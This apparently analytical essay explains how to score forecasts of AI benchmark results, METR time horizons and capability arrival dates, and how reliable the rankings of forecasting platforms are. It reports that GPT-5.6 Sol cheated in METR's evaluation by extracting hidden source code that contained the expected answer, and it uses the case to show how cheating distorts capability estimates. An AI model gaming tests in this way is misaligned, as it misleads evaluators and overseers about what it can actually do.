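Scores in index points are hard to interpret, so the organiser can divide them by a rate of progress known when the question opened. If the index had been rising by 12 points a year, an error of 6 points is half a year of progress. If the publisher may rescale the index while the question is open, forecasters can instead predict where a new model will fall on a scale that puts the weaker of two existing models at 0 and the better one at 1. A value of 1.5 would mean that the new model is half as far above the better model as that model is above the weaker one. This number stays the same if the publisher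 shifts or stretches the index, but it can change if the publisher re-estimates the models' relative positions.

Ratios of differences are meaningful on an index even though ratios of values are not. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported in November 2026 that the scores of Anthropic's models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A forecast of that factor can be scored on the log scale, because a growth rate has a meaningful zero. If growth could stop or turn negative, the natural scale is safer.

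### Records that can only rise

Many questions ask for the best score so far on some benchmark by a given date. This number cannot fall below the current record, but forecasters often overlook that lower bound when they submit a standard curve. If the record is 60% and a forecaster submits a bell curve with a mean of 65% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, she puts 31% of her probability on impossible scores below 60%.

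The organiser can repair such forecasts by replacing every value x with max(x, 60). The record is known when the forecasts are submitted, so the score stays proper. For this curve, the repair improves the CRPS by 0.34 points whatever the outcome, which is small compared with an expected score of several points.

The problem is larger under the log score, and fixing it requires a decision. Moving the 31% to exactly 60 gives a 31% chance of no new record. Cutting off the impossible part and scaling up the rest treats a new record as certain, and improves the log score by 0.37 for every outcome above 60. These are different forecasts, so the organiser should ask for the probability of no new record separately. The log score is then minus the logarithm of that probability if the record stands, and minus the logarithm of the density at the new record if it is broken.

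The lower bound only holds if nobody revises the old values. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, a penalty term that had made all its fitted curves too shallow. According to METR, this lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A forecaster who had treated the published record as a floor could have been wrong solely because of the correction. The question text should either use values as first published or state that the record may go down.

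### A forecast of a jump

Suppose the best score on a difficult new benchmark is 1%. By the end of the year it will either still be 1% or, if a new method works, have jumped to 60%, and the true chance of the jump is 20%. One forecaster reports this 20% and another reports only 1%. A third doesn't give probabilities and submits a single middling guess of 20%. Their scores are as follows:

| Forecast | CRPS, no jump | CRPS, jump | Expected CRPS | Log score, no jump | Log score, jump | Expected log score |
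|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of a jump | 2.4 | 37.8 | 9.4 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 1% chance of a jump | 0.006 | 57.8 | 11.6 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.93 |
| Single guess of 20% | 19 | 40 | 23.2 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

For the two forecasts with probabilities, the CRPS is 59 times the Brier score for the yes/no question "Will there be a jump?", because each of the 59 one-point steps between the two outcomes adds the same squared error. For the forecaster who said 20%, that error is 0.04 if there is no jump and 0.64 if there is one.

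Scoring on another scale would change only the factor of 59, which would become 4.1 on the log scale and 5.0 on the logit scale. This would change the question's weight relative to other questions, but not which of the two forecasters scores better on it.

The truthful forecast has the better expected score, but it scores worse whenever no jump comes, which is four times out of five. One question is therefore weak evidence of who understood the risk. The truthful forecaster's gain from one jump offsets the losses from about 8.5 questions without a jump under the CRPS, and about 14 under the log score. With 15 independent questions like this one, the truthful forecaster has an 83% chance of leading under the CRPS and a 96% chance under the log score. Under the CRPS, it takes about 50 questions for that chance to reach 95%.

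Real jumps are unlikely to be independent, because one strong model can raise scores on many benchmarks at once. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 is about as high as the jump in the example. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the head of the foundation behind the benchmark called the model's performance a "meaningful step change". OpenAI claimed at the same time that the model had saturated two other benchmarks. An exercise with questions on all three benchmarks would have been closer to one test of jump forecasts than to three.

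### The middling guess

The guess of 20% is the worst of the three forecasts on average under either rule. Nobody expects that result, since the score will be either 1% or 60%. If the exercise only accepts single numbers and uses the absolute error, the forecaster should report the median of her beliefs, 1%, which has an expected error of 11.8 percentage points. Reporting the mean, 12.8%, would raise the expected error to 18.9 points.

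However, the CRPS penalizes the middling guess only lightly when the jump does come. Although the guess gave the jump no chance, it scores 40, far better than the 57.8 of the forecaster who gave the jump a 1% chance. On the log scale, the guess even scores better than the truthful forecast, with 1.1 against 2.6.

Du objects to the CRPS because, for any forecast, the outcome with the best CRPS is the forecast's own median, even if the forecast puts no probability there. His example compares two forecasts with two peaks each, and it also applies to benchmark scores. Suppose one forecaster gives equal chances to scores of 1% and 60%, another gives equal chances to 30% and 95%, and the outcome is 30%. The first forecaster gave this outcome no probability and the second gave it 50%, but the first gets the better CRPS, at 14.8 against 16.3. Under the log score, the first forecaster's penalty is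 infinite and the second's is 0.69.

The result is less perverse than it looks, because the second forecaster also gave a 50% chance to a score 65 points too high. Under the CRPS, this error outweighs the credit for naming the right value. The log score, or a yes/no question about the jump, is a better test of whether forecasters recognised that a benchmark would either stall or jump.

### When the published value is an estimate

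An incident count can be wrong, but the editors can list the incidents it includes. METR has to infer a time horizon from about 230 tasks, most of which a model attempts several times. It fits the logit curve described above to the results and reads off the 50% time horizon. It then estimates the margin of error by repeating the calculation on random resamples of the tasks and attempts.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate is 11 hours and 59 minutes, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out. METR's March post shows how much the estimate depends on choices in the analysis:

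| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Use only the tasks that METR keeps private | Opus 4.6 falls to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Count all tasks under 15 minutes as solved | Opus 4.6 falls to about 9 hours |
| Fit other reasonable curves | Recent models fall by up to 35% |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | Recent models fall by 10–15% |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | The best models fall by perhaps 30%, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |

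The second row is odd because solving every short task would be better than what the model actually did. Failures on short tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% later, so a model could improve on short tasks and get a lower time horizon. METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these analysis choices.

If one forecaster had predicted 8 hours for Opus 4.6 and another 12, the second would win if scored against the published figure, and the first if scored against the figure for private tasks. So the organiser has to commit to one figure in advance. It also helps to rescore everyone afterwards against the plausible alternatives and report whether the ranking changes.

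### Scoring under measurement error

A proper score against a published estimate rewards forecasters for predicting the estimate rather than the true capability, so they have to allow for measurement error as well. Suppose a forecaster's belief about the logarithm of the true time horizon has a standard deviation of σ, and measurement adds an independent error with a standard deviation of s. Her forecast for the logarithm of the published estimate should then have a standard deviation of √(σ² + s²).

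The interval for Opus 4.6 corresponds to a measurement error s of roughly 0.66. If a forecaster's uncertainty about the true value is σ = 0.35, her best forecast of the published value has a standard deviation of 0.75, and her expected CRPS is 0.42 on the log scale. Someone who knew the true value could expect 0.37 at best. If she forgets the measurement error and reports a standard deviation of 0.35, her expected CRPS rises only to 0.46, but her expected log score gets worse by 1.0.

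The relevant error is probably smaller than this. All models attempt much the same tasks, so a task selection that overstates one model's capability is likely to overstate the next one's too. Forecasts extrapolated from earlier published values already include the shared part of the error.

When single-number forecasts are scored by squared error on the log scale, independent measurement error with a mean of zero adds its variance, s², to every forecaster's expected score. This makes the comparison noisier but doesn't change which forecaster has the best expected score.

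Averaging each forecaster's score over the range of values that the publisher considers plausible takes the whole margin of error into account, but it can make matters worse. The average is the expected score for an outcome drawn from the publisher's distribution. If that distribution is centred on the estimate with standard deviation s, the outcome includes measurement error twice, once in the estimate and once in the draw. The best report then has a variance of σ² + 2s². Averaging rewards the forecaster's belief about the true value only if the publisher's distribution correctly describes what is known about that value, including what was known before the test. METR's resampling intervals are not designed to do that.

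### One model, three time horizons

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June 2026, cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates in its summary of the evaluation:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
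| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempt left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest and highest estimates are more than 4.5 doublings apart, which is at least a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. A forecaster who had predicted 12 hours would have a log error of 0.06 under the standard method and 1.78 with the attempts left out. For a forecaster who had predicted 80 hours, the errors would be 1.96 and 0.12.

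METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. A question that refers only to "METR's estimate" would probably resolve to 11.3 hours, the result of the standard method, but the organiser would then be scoring people on a number that METR itself does not trust. It is better to decide beforehand that if the publisher calls a measurement unreliable, the question is void or counts only in a coarser form.

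### Outcomes beyond the measurable range

METR's time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview is "at least 16 hours". When METR added the model to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on 8 May 2026, it posted a notice there that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. None of those tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so a much longer estimate depends mainly on the shape of the fitted curve.

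In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) predicted a time horizon of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos before METR's evaluation, based on how general capability scores had tracked time horizons in earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* extrapolated from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon and predicted 87 hours. The two forecasts differ by 2.4 doublings, or about ten months of progress, but a result of "at least 16 hours" is compatible with both.

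The organiser can score such a censored outcome by capping the outcome and every forecast at the same limit τ, here 16 hours. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) sets out this method for forecasts of when something will happen, and the method also works for any quantity with a fixed upper limit of measurement. The CRPS then integrates only over thresholds below τ. The log score becomes a reversed form of the censored likelihood score, equal to the ordinary log score below τ and to −log(1 − F(τ)) from τ upwards. Both rules reward honest forecasts of everything below the limit.

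If the two forecasts had been bell curves on the log scale, centred on 16 and 87 hours and each with a standard deviation of 0.7, they would have given "at least 16 hours" probabilities of 50% and 99%. The capped log scores would be 0.69 and 0.01, and the capped CRPS on the log scale 0.08 and 0.00. The higher forecast scores better, but a forecast of 1,000 hours would have done at least as well, because a censored outcome like this can show that a forecast was too low but not that it was too high.

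Capping also simplifies the case of GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimates of 71 and over 270 hours both become "at least 16 hours", so the organiser only has to choose between that and 11.3 hours. The choice would still determine which forecaster scores better, but by a much smaller margin than without the cap. Their log errors would be 0.06 and 0.35 with 11.3 hours, and 0.29 and 0 with "at least 16 hours".

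Leaving out the models that exceed the limit would instead bias the forecasts. As Taggart and colleagues show for unresolved events, forecasters then do best by reporting what they would believe if they knew the outcome would fall below τ. A forecaster who gave Mythos Preview a 50% chance of passing 16 hours would therefore report 0%. The same bias can arise if the publisher decides which values appear. METR publishes only estimates it is confident in, and its tracker lists several recent models without a time horizon. METR attributes these gaps to limited capacity, but if it also withholds figures for models too capable for its tasks, most of the missing values will be high.

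Forecasts of the mean time horizon cannot be scored when outcomes are capped at 16 hours. Two forecasts can assign the same probabilities below 16 hours but have very different means because their tails extend to different lengths. Forecasts of the median and other quantiles can still be scored by treating any forecast quantile above 16 hours as 16 hours.

The organiser has to fix the limit before the forecasts come in and apply it to every model, including any for which the publisher reports a higher number. METR announced its 16-hour limit only when it published the result for Mythos Preview. An organiser could have set a similar limit earlier by looking at the longest tasks in the suite.

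A later test may put a number on a censored outcome, but that number may not measure the same quantity. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). In a November update, it added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) describes the update in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relying on reporting by The Information, and writes that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If the new suite gives a figure for Mythos Preview, that figure will depend on tasks that did not exist when people made their forecasts. An organiser who wants to use such figures should say so in the question text; otherwise, the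 outcome remains "at least 16 hours".

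## Scoring forecasts of when a capability will arrive

An organiser can turn a question about a level into one about a date. Forecasters then predict the day a model first reaches 60% on a benchmark, instead of the best score at the end of 2028. If the measure is a record that can only rise, a forecaster's answers to both questions reflect the same beliefs. Anyone who gives a 30% chance that the record will be at least 60% at the end of 2028 must also give a 30% chance that a model will reach 60% by then.

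Forecasting a date avoids some of the problems with forecasting a score level. The date is the same whether the organiser measures scores in points or logits, and the 100% ceiling doesn't matter if the target is well below it. However, the date does not show how large a jump was. If the target is 60%, a jump in the record from 40% to 61% gives the same date as a jump from 40% to 95% on that day. The question text should say whether arrival means the day of the test, of its publication or of the model's release, because these can be months apart.

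### A date as a series of yes/no questions

A date forecast gives a probability F(t) that the capability will arrive by time t, for every t. It therefore answers a series of questions of the form "Will the capability arrive by the end of year t?" Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to arrival by the end of 2027, 35% by the end of 2028 and 50% by the end of 2029. If the capability arrives in 2028, her Brier scores for the three questions are 0.04, 0.42 and 0.25. Adding up such scores over all years gives the RPS of her forecast, and using days instead of years gives the CRPS.

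The log score splits into yearly parts differently. The forecaster gave arrival in 2028 a probability of 15%, for a penalty of −log 0.15 = 1.90, which is the sum of a penalty for 2027 and one for 2028. She gave an 80% chance of no arrival in 2027, for a penalty of 0.22. Given no arrival in 2027, her chance for 2028 was 15/80, or about 19%, for a penalty of 1.67. An organiser can therefore add 0.22 to her score at the end of 2027 and 1.67 a year later, without revising the earlier figure.

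### Open questions and "never"

Organisers usually want scores long before every capability on their list has arrived. The simplest solution is to score only the arrivals so far, but this favors people who forecast early dates. Suppose each of ten capabilities is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next five years. After one year, two have arrived, both at mid-year. An honest forecaster spread her probability evenly over the five years, and a rival spread his evenly over the first year alone:

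| Forecast for every capability | Average CRPS, the two arrivals only | Average CRPS up to the end of year one, all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over five years | 14.6 months | 1.0 months |
| Evenly over one year | 1.0 months | 3.4 months |

The rival scores too well in the middle column because it leaves out eight of the rival's predictions that have already failed. The last column includes all ten capabilities but counts only the thresholds that have passed. We explain this method below.

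A forecaster may also give some probability to the capability never arriving. If it does arrive, her ordinary CRPS is infinite, however well she predicted the date. For example, if she gives "never" a 10% chance, F(t) levels off at 90%. Once the capability arrives, every later threshold adds at least 0.1² = 0.01 to her score, and there are infinitely many later thresholds.

Replacing "never" with a distant date makes the penalty depend on an arbitrary choice. For an arrival at the start of 2030, the 10% would add 0.7 years to her CRPS if "never" meant 2100 and 9.7 years if it meant 3000. The log score does not have this problem, since it uses only the density at the arrival date. But no one can observe that a capability will never arrive, only that it has not arrived by the scoring date.

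### Calendar time or log time

Errors in a date can be measured in months or as ratios of waiting times. Suppose a capability arrives 24 months after the question opens, and two forecasters predicted 6 and 48 months:

| Forecast | Error in calendar time | Error in log time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18 months | 1.39 |
| 48 months | 24 months | 0.69 |

If a capability arrives after 24 months, a 6-month forecast is closer in calendar time than a 48-month forecast, because it is off by 18 months rather than 24. The 48-month forecast is closer in log time because it is off by a factor of two rather than four.

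The choice between calendar time and log time matters for jumps because they make capabilities arrive early. A capability expected in 24 months can arrive at most 24 months early, but there is no limit to how late it can be. In calendar time, an arrival after 3 months gives an error of 21 months, and an arrival after 72 months gives an error of 48. In log time, the early arrival gives the larger error, 2.08 against 1.10. Log time therefore suits an organiser who mainly wants to know who anticipated a jump, while calendar time suits one for whom every month of error costs the same, for example in salaries for a team hired too soon.

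Errors in log time also depend on the day the organiser starts counting from. If two people predict 18 and 32 months and the capability arrives after 24, their log errors are equal, at 0.29. If the organiser starts counting a year later, the same predictions become 6 and 20 months, the capability arrives after 12, and the errors become 0.69 and 0.51. The rules therefore have to name the starting day, which should be the same for all forecasts in a comparison.

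### Scoring against the earlier of the event and today

The method used above for time horizons beyond 16 hours also works for dates, with the scoring date τ as the limit. The outcome is the arrival date or τ, whichever comes first. The organiser moves all of the forecast's probability after τ to a single outcome, "not yet", and can then calculate a provisional score while the question is still open.

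A proper rule remains proper because the organiser transforms the forecast and the outcome in the same way, as with the logarithm of a count. Strict propriety needs a slightly different definition. A provisional score is strictly proper if an honest report has the best expected score and any other report with the same expected score gives the same probability of arrival by every date before τ.

The CRPS and the log score both meet this definition in their provisional forms. For a capability that arrives at time t, the provisional CRPS is

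∫ from 0 to τ of (F(s) − 1{t ≤ s})² ds.

This is a threshold-weighted CRPS with a weight of 1 before τ and 0 afterwards. For every date with nonzero weight, we already know whether the capability had arrived. Since the integral stops at τ, a forecaster can give "never" any probability without an infinite penalty. The provisional log score, as for capped time horizons, is the ordinary log score if the capability arrives before τ and −log(1 − F(τ)) otherwise.

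*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) derives similar versions of the pinball and Brier scores. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends before every patient has had the event under study. The general principle comes from *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, which also tested such scores in simulations and on financial risk, inflation and climate data. The scores had excellent statistical power to distinguish between forecasts, compared with other ways of restricting a score to part of the range.

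### Two forecasters and a capability that has not arrived

Suppose a new training method will soon be tested. One forecaster thinks it will either deliver a capability quickly or fail. She gives arrival a 30% chance within one year and 36% within two. Another expects a slow build-up and gives 12% within one year and 60% within two. Both spread their probability evenly within each year. These are their provisional scores:

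| Forecast and rule | After one year, no arrival | After two years, no arrival | After two years, arrival at 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick or not at all, CRPS | 0.36 months | 1.67 months | 3.53 months |
| Slow build-up, CRPS | 0.06 months | 1.84 months | 2.08 months |
| Quick or not at all, log score | 0.36 | 0.45 | 2.81 |
| Slow build-up, log score | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

After one year without an arrival, the build-up forecast scores better under both rules because it gave the first year a lower probability. After a second year without one, the order reverses because the build-up forecast had put 48% on that year. If the capability had arrived at 18 months, the build-up forecast would have scored clearly better.

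The lead after one year is weak evidence. Even if the first forecaster's probabilities are exactly right, there is a 70% chance that the capability will not arrive in the first year and her rival will be ahead. As with forecasts of a jump, an organiser needs many unrelated questions before the ranking is reliable.

To compare questions that have been open for different lengths of time, the organiser can divide the CRPS by the time elapsed. After two years without an arrival, the scores of 1.67 and 1.84 months become 0.070 and 0.077. These are the average Brier scores on the "by this date?" questions answered so far.

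A provisional score doesn't measure what a forecaster believes about the period after the scoring date. The first forecaster gave a 64% chance that the capability would not arrive within two years, and her scores in the table would be the same whether she expected it a month after that or never. Likewise, if one person expects general AI in 2035 and another in 2060, and neither gives it any real chance before 2029, their provisional scores at the end of 2028 will be nearly equal. Much of the disagreement about long-range AI forecasts may be about years that can't be scored yet.

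### When to stop the clock

The organiser should announce the scoring dates in advance, because in the example the leader after one year is different from the leader after two. The CRPS has to cover the whole period up to the announced date, even if the capability arrives earlier. If scoring stopped on arrival, the right answer to every "by this date?" question before then would be no, so forecasters would score best by giving arrival no chance at all.

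Scoring thresholds after τ only when the capability arrived before τ causes the opposite problem. The Survival-CRPS does this by using the full CRPS if the capability has arrived and the provisional CRPS if it has not. Whenever the later thresholds count, the right answer to all of them is yes. A forecaster who thinks the capability may arrive before τ, but may also come later or never, therefore improves her expected score by moving all her probability for "later or never" to just after τ. Jonkers and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this rule need not be proper.

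Results can also take time to become public. If developers publish a benchmark score up to two months after the test, a capability that seems not to have arrived today may have arrived last month. Setting τ two months before the day of scoring avoids most such errors.

Sometimes the record ends on a day nobody chose in advance, such as when a publisher stops running a benchmark. Jonkers and colleagues extend the method to such cases. The log score needs no further adjustment. For the CRPS, each threshold after an arrival gets a weight equal to the chance that the record would have lasted that long, given that it lasted until the arrival. The organiser must estimate this chance separately from the forecasts. In simulations by Jonkers and colleagues, scores built this way ranked the true forecast correctly, while scores that took the missing information from the forecast being scored sometimes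 reversed the ranking.

The extension assumes that the time at which the record ends gives no information about the arrival date beyond what is already known. This assumption may not hold for AI, because a publisher could retire a benchmark precisely because models are about to master it. The record would then tend to end just before an arrival, and treating that end as random would favor forecasts that are too late.

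### Questions that resolve early on Metaculus

So far we have assumed that each forecaster submits one forecast. On Metaculus, people can change their forecasts while a question is open, and the platform averages their scores over time. If the event happens early, the platform gives a score of zero for each day left until the scheduled closing date and includes those days in the average. Metaculus calls this score truncation.

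Leaving the remaining days out would pay people to inflate their early probabilities. Metaculus shows this with a worked example about someone who may lose his job, but the numbers fit a capability equally well. Suppose a question asks whether a capability will arrive this year. A forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a launch in the first week will bring it. If it does not, there is a 5% chance that it will arrive at the very end of the year. Her honest forecast is 24% in the first week and 5% from then on. These are her expected scores on the platform's Baseline scale, where higher is better, a forecast of 50% gets 0 and a correct forecast made with certainty gets 100:

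| Forecast | Remaining days left out | Remaining days count as zero |
|---|---|---|
| 24% in the first week, then 5% | +36 | +56 |
| 99% in the first week, then 5% | +68 | +48 |

If the average leaves out the remaining days, the first week makes up all of it when the capability arrives that week, but only 1/52 of it otherwise. By the earlier rule for such outcome-dependent weights, her best report for that week would be about 93%. If the remaining days count as zero, the first week has a weight of 1/52 in every case, so her best report is her honest forecast.

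Sempere and Lawsen (2021) proved in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that Good Judgment Open's scoring rule at the time also sometimes let a forecaster improve her expected score by reporting a much higher probability than she believed. They describe the effect as large.

Under truncation, an early jump hardly affects the ranking, although it may be the event the organiser most wanted people to foresee. If the capability arrives in the first week, someone who said 99% earns only about 2 points for the year, and someone who said 24% loses about 2. A provisional CRPS on date forecasts submitted at the start avoids this problem because, after an early arrival, it keeps adding penalties until τ for everyone who expected the capability later.

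### Date ranges with an open end

A date question on Metaculus covers a fixed range, such as 2027 to 2040. If the upper bound is open, forecasters can also put probability on later dates. When the date falls within the range, Metaculus uses the log of the forecast density. When the date falls beyond the range, it scores the total probability past the bound, as it would for the yes/no question "Will the date be later than 2040?" This rule is the provisional log score with τ set to the end of the range. A forecaster who put 30% beyond 2040 gets the same score whether she expected the capability in 2041 or never.

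An open bound therefore lets forecasters express a belief in "never" without an infinite penalty, but the question stays open until 2040 if the capability does not arrive sooner. An organiser who wants results in 2030 has to calculate a provisional score for that year or ask separate questions that close earlier.

Metaculus's Baseline score compares a forecast with a flat distribution that puts 5% of its probability beyond each open bound, according to the version of the rules that explains the calculation. Suppose a forecaster puts 30% beyond an open upper bound of 2040 and spreads the other 70% evenly over the range. If the capability arrives before then, she scores about −15, because the baseline had 95% there. If it does not, her score is positive, because she gave that outcome six times the baseline's 5%. Her score therefore depends partly on how plausible that 5% was, and it may be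 far too low for a distant capability. Comparing two forecasters' scores on the same question avoids this problem, since the baseline cancels.

### A track record on AI questions

An earlier analysis, *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, scored the platform's forecasts about AI with the Brier score for yes/no questions and the CRPS for continuous ones. Lower is better for both:

| Forecast | Brier score, yes/no questions | CRPS, continuous questions |
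|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction (the forecasters' combined view) | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction (the platform's own combination) | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.250 | 0.172 |

The Community Prediction improved on the baseline by 44% on continuous questions and by 17% on yes/no questions. According to the analysis, forecasters did better on continuous questions. However, Metaculus counts questions about both numbers and dates as continuous, so the CRPS of 0.096 does not measure skill at predicting arrival dates.

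A track record on dates would also need to include capabilities that have not arrived. An open-ended question resolves early only if the capability arrives, so the resolved questions contain too many early arrivals. Provisional scores for the open questions would correct this bias if the platform has kept the full forecast distributions.

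## How AI forecasting exercises score, and how far their rankings can be trusted

Metaculus ranks forecasters by log scores, but the 2023 analysis of its AI record scored continuous questions with the CRPS. The Community Prediction's lead over the Metaculus Prediction on those questions was so small that the log score could reverse it. The analysis therefore doesn't show which of the two was better by log score.

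Other exercises use different rules. FutureEval is Metaculus's benchmark for AI forecasters. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), compares language models with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Both cover world events in general, including AI. The newsletter publisher AI Digest runs a yearly survey on AI progress, and FRI surveys a standing panel of experts called LEAP.

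| Exercise | What people or models submit | Rule | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Probabilities and full distributions | Baseline and peer scores, built on the log score | Probability on the exact outcome, from early on |
| FutureEval | The same | Peer and head-to-head scores | The same, relative to other forecasters |
| ForecastBench | Yes/no probabilities | Brier score adjusted for difficulty | Being right about a threshold |
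| AI Digest survey | Medians, optional 80% intervals, yes/no probabilities | A leaderboard score whose formula the published analyses omit | Unclear |
| LEAP scenario question | Predicted shares of the panel's vote | None until the panel votes | Predicting the panel's opinion |

### Metaculus's two scores

The baseline score compares a forecast with a flat one. On a yes/no question it is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability assigned to the actual outcome. A forecast of 80% scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. Metaculus accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%, so the score runs from −897 to +99.9.

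For a continuous question, the platform rescales the question's range to length 1 and takes the forecast's density f at the outcome. The score is 50 × ln(f/b), where b is the density of the flat baseline, which is 1 if both ends of the range are closed and slightly less if one is open. Densities can go from 0.01 to about 35, so scores fall between −230 and +183.

The peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's. The limits Metaculus publishes for continuous questions (±408) imply that it halves the result on those questions, so the same advantage in log score earns half as many points as on a yes/no question. Both scores keep the log score's incentive to be honest, because they only subtract something the forecaster can't influence.

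### Does the added 0.01 keep the rule proper?

Metaculus adds a uniform layer of height 0.01 to every density, so that no outcome within the range can produce an infinite penalty. Suppose that it scores the mixture 0.99f + 0.01u, where f is the submitted density and u is the flat density. A forecaster with the belief p gets the best expected log score if this mixture equals p. She should therefore submit

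f = (p − 0.01u)/0.99,

which differs from p unless her belief is flat. If Metaculus instead puts the layer on top without scaling f down, the best report is 1.01p − 0.01u, which is almost the same. Wherever the formula gives a negative number, she should submit zero and rescale the rest.

The Metaculus score is therefore not exactly proper for the density a forecaster submits. It is proper for the curve after the addition, provided that the density she believes never falls below 0.01. The difference is tiny in practice. If she gives a 2% chance to the upper half of the range and spreads her probability evenly within each half, her best report for the upper half is 1.5%, which raises her expected baseline score by 0.03 points compared with reporting 2%.

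The layer matters more when the outcome is a surprise. On questions with whole-number answers, no outcome can have a probability below 0.01 divided by the number of outcomes in the range. For a range of 0 to 100 incidents, that floor is about 0.01%. In the earlier deepfake example, an outcome of 40 gave the Poisson forecast a log score of 28.2 and the geometric forecast 6.2. The floor reduces the Poisson forecast's penalty to 9.2, so the gap between them shrinks from 22 to 3. A forecaster who thought a jump practically impossible is therefore penalized much less when it happens, though she still scores worse than one who thought it more likely.

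Another loophole was large enough to affect rankings. When the answer must be a whole number but the platform treats the question as continuous, a bot can concentrate its probability density around the whole numbers and leave none in between. Metaculus calls the result a "porcupine distribution". If the spikes cover half the range, the density at every possible answer doubles, which adds about 35 points without better knowledge of the outcome. The best bots in FutureEval's spring 2026 season averaged only about 19 points. People have to build their distributions by clicking on a screen and can't easily do this, so Metaculus converts such questions to the whole-number format when it notices them.

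### The range changes the baseline score

The baseline score also depends on the range the question writer chooses. Suppose a forecaster puts all her probability between 0 and 500 incidents. If the writer extends the top of the range from 500 to 1,000, her density on the unit axis doubles, and she gains 35 points whatever the outcome.

The axis spacing has a similar effect. For a time-horizon question with a range of 1 to 100 hours, the flat baseline gives equal probability to every hour on a linear axis, and to every doubling on a logarithmic axis. If the outcome is 5 hours, the same forecast scores 73 points lower on the logarithmic axis, because the baseline there gives more probability to short horizons. If the outcome is 80 hours, it scores 66 points higher.

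Scoring results beyond an open bound as yes/no also creates a sudden step in the score at the bound. Suppose a question has a range of 0 to 500 incidents with an open upper bound. A forecaster gives a 20% probability to counts above 500, and her density just below the bound is half that of a flat distribution over the range. Her baseline score is −32 if the count is 499, but +69 if it is 501 or 5,000, because her 20% is four times the 5% that the baseline gives to counts above 500.

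Comparing two forecasters on the same question cancels these effects, except for the added layer of 0.01, which puts 0.5% on horizons of 50 to 100 hours on the linear axis but only 0.15% on the logarithmic axis. Average baseline scores are a poor way to compare people who answered different questions, since one of them may have chosen questions with wide ranges. Metaculus recommends the peer score for such comparisons, but its weakness is that it depends on who else answered.

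### Prizes that reward exaggeration

In its current tournaments, Metaculus adds up each forecaster's peer scores and divides the prize money in proportion to the square of each total. Forecasters with a negative total get nothing. Metaculus calls this method "essentially proper" if there are enough independent questions, and the number needed can be calculated.

Suppose a forecaster believes that each of several independent jumps has a 20% chance, while everyone else says 10%. She submits the same probability for all of them, and her result hardly changes the total that the others share. These reports maximise her expected prize:

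| Independent questions | Best report | Expected prize, compared with reporting 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 11 times as large |
| 10 | About 40% | 2 times as large |
| 100 | About 23% | 7% larger |
| 1,000 | About 20.3% | 0.1% larger |

Squaring scores to set prizes encourages forecasters to take risks, because a very good result pays more than two fairly good ones and a bad result pays no less than a mediocre one. In a tournament with one question, a forecaster who wins money only if the capability jump happens may as well give it a probability near 100%. With a thousand questions, luck averages out and reporting her true probabilities is nearly optimal. An AI tournament with 100 questions can still reward risk-taking as much as one with 10, because jumps on different benchmarks are rarely independent.

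The method Metaculus used until March 2024 was worse. It made each forecaster's prize proportional to the exponential of her summed scores, multiplied by a factor for participation. The exponential undoes the logarithm, which gives something close to the improper rule in the die example. A forecaster whose share of the pool is small maximises her expected prize by reporting probabilities near 0% or 100%, however many questions there are.

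Sempere and Lawsen criticised Metaculus tournaments in 2021 for encouraging people to distort their probabilities for a chance at one of the few paid places. They also objected that tournaments discourage sharing information. Peer scores do not remove that problem because they add up to zero on each question, so a forecaster who publishes a useful fact helps her rivals and lowers her own score.

Even without prize money, a ranking can distort forecasts if people care about coming first. An organiser can weaken the incentive to distort by paying everyone a fixed amount plus or minus a multiple of their score, with no bonus for rank. This rewards honest forecasts, but someone has to cover the losses or accept a small multiple. Metaculus avoids the issue in one part of FutureEval by paying its professional forecasters for participating.

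### FutureEval: professionals against bots

In FutureEval, Metaculus runs a continuous leaderboard of models that all receive the same simple prompt. It converts their head-to-head scores into a skill score, arbitrarily set to 0 for OpenAI's older model GPT-4o. It compares AI with people in separate tournaments, using bots that developers have built around such models.

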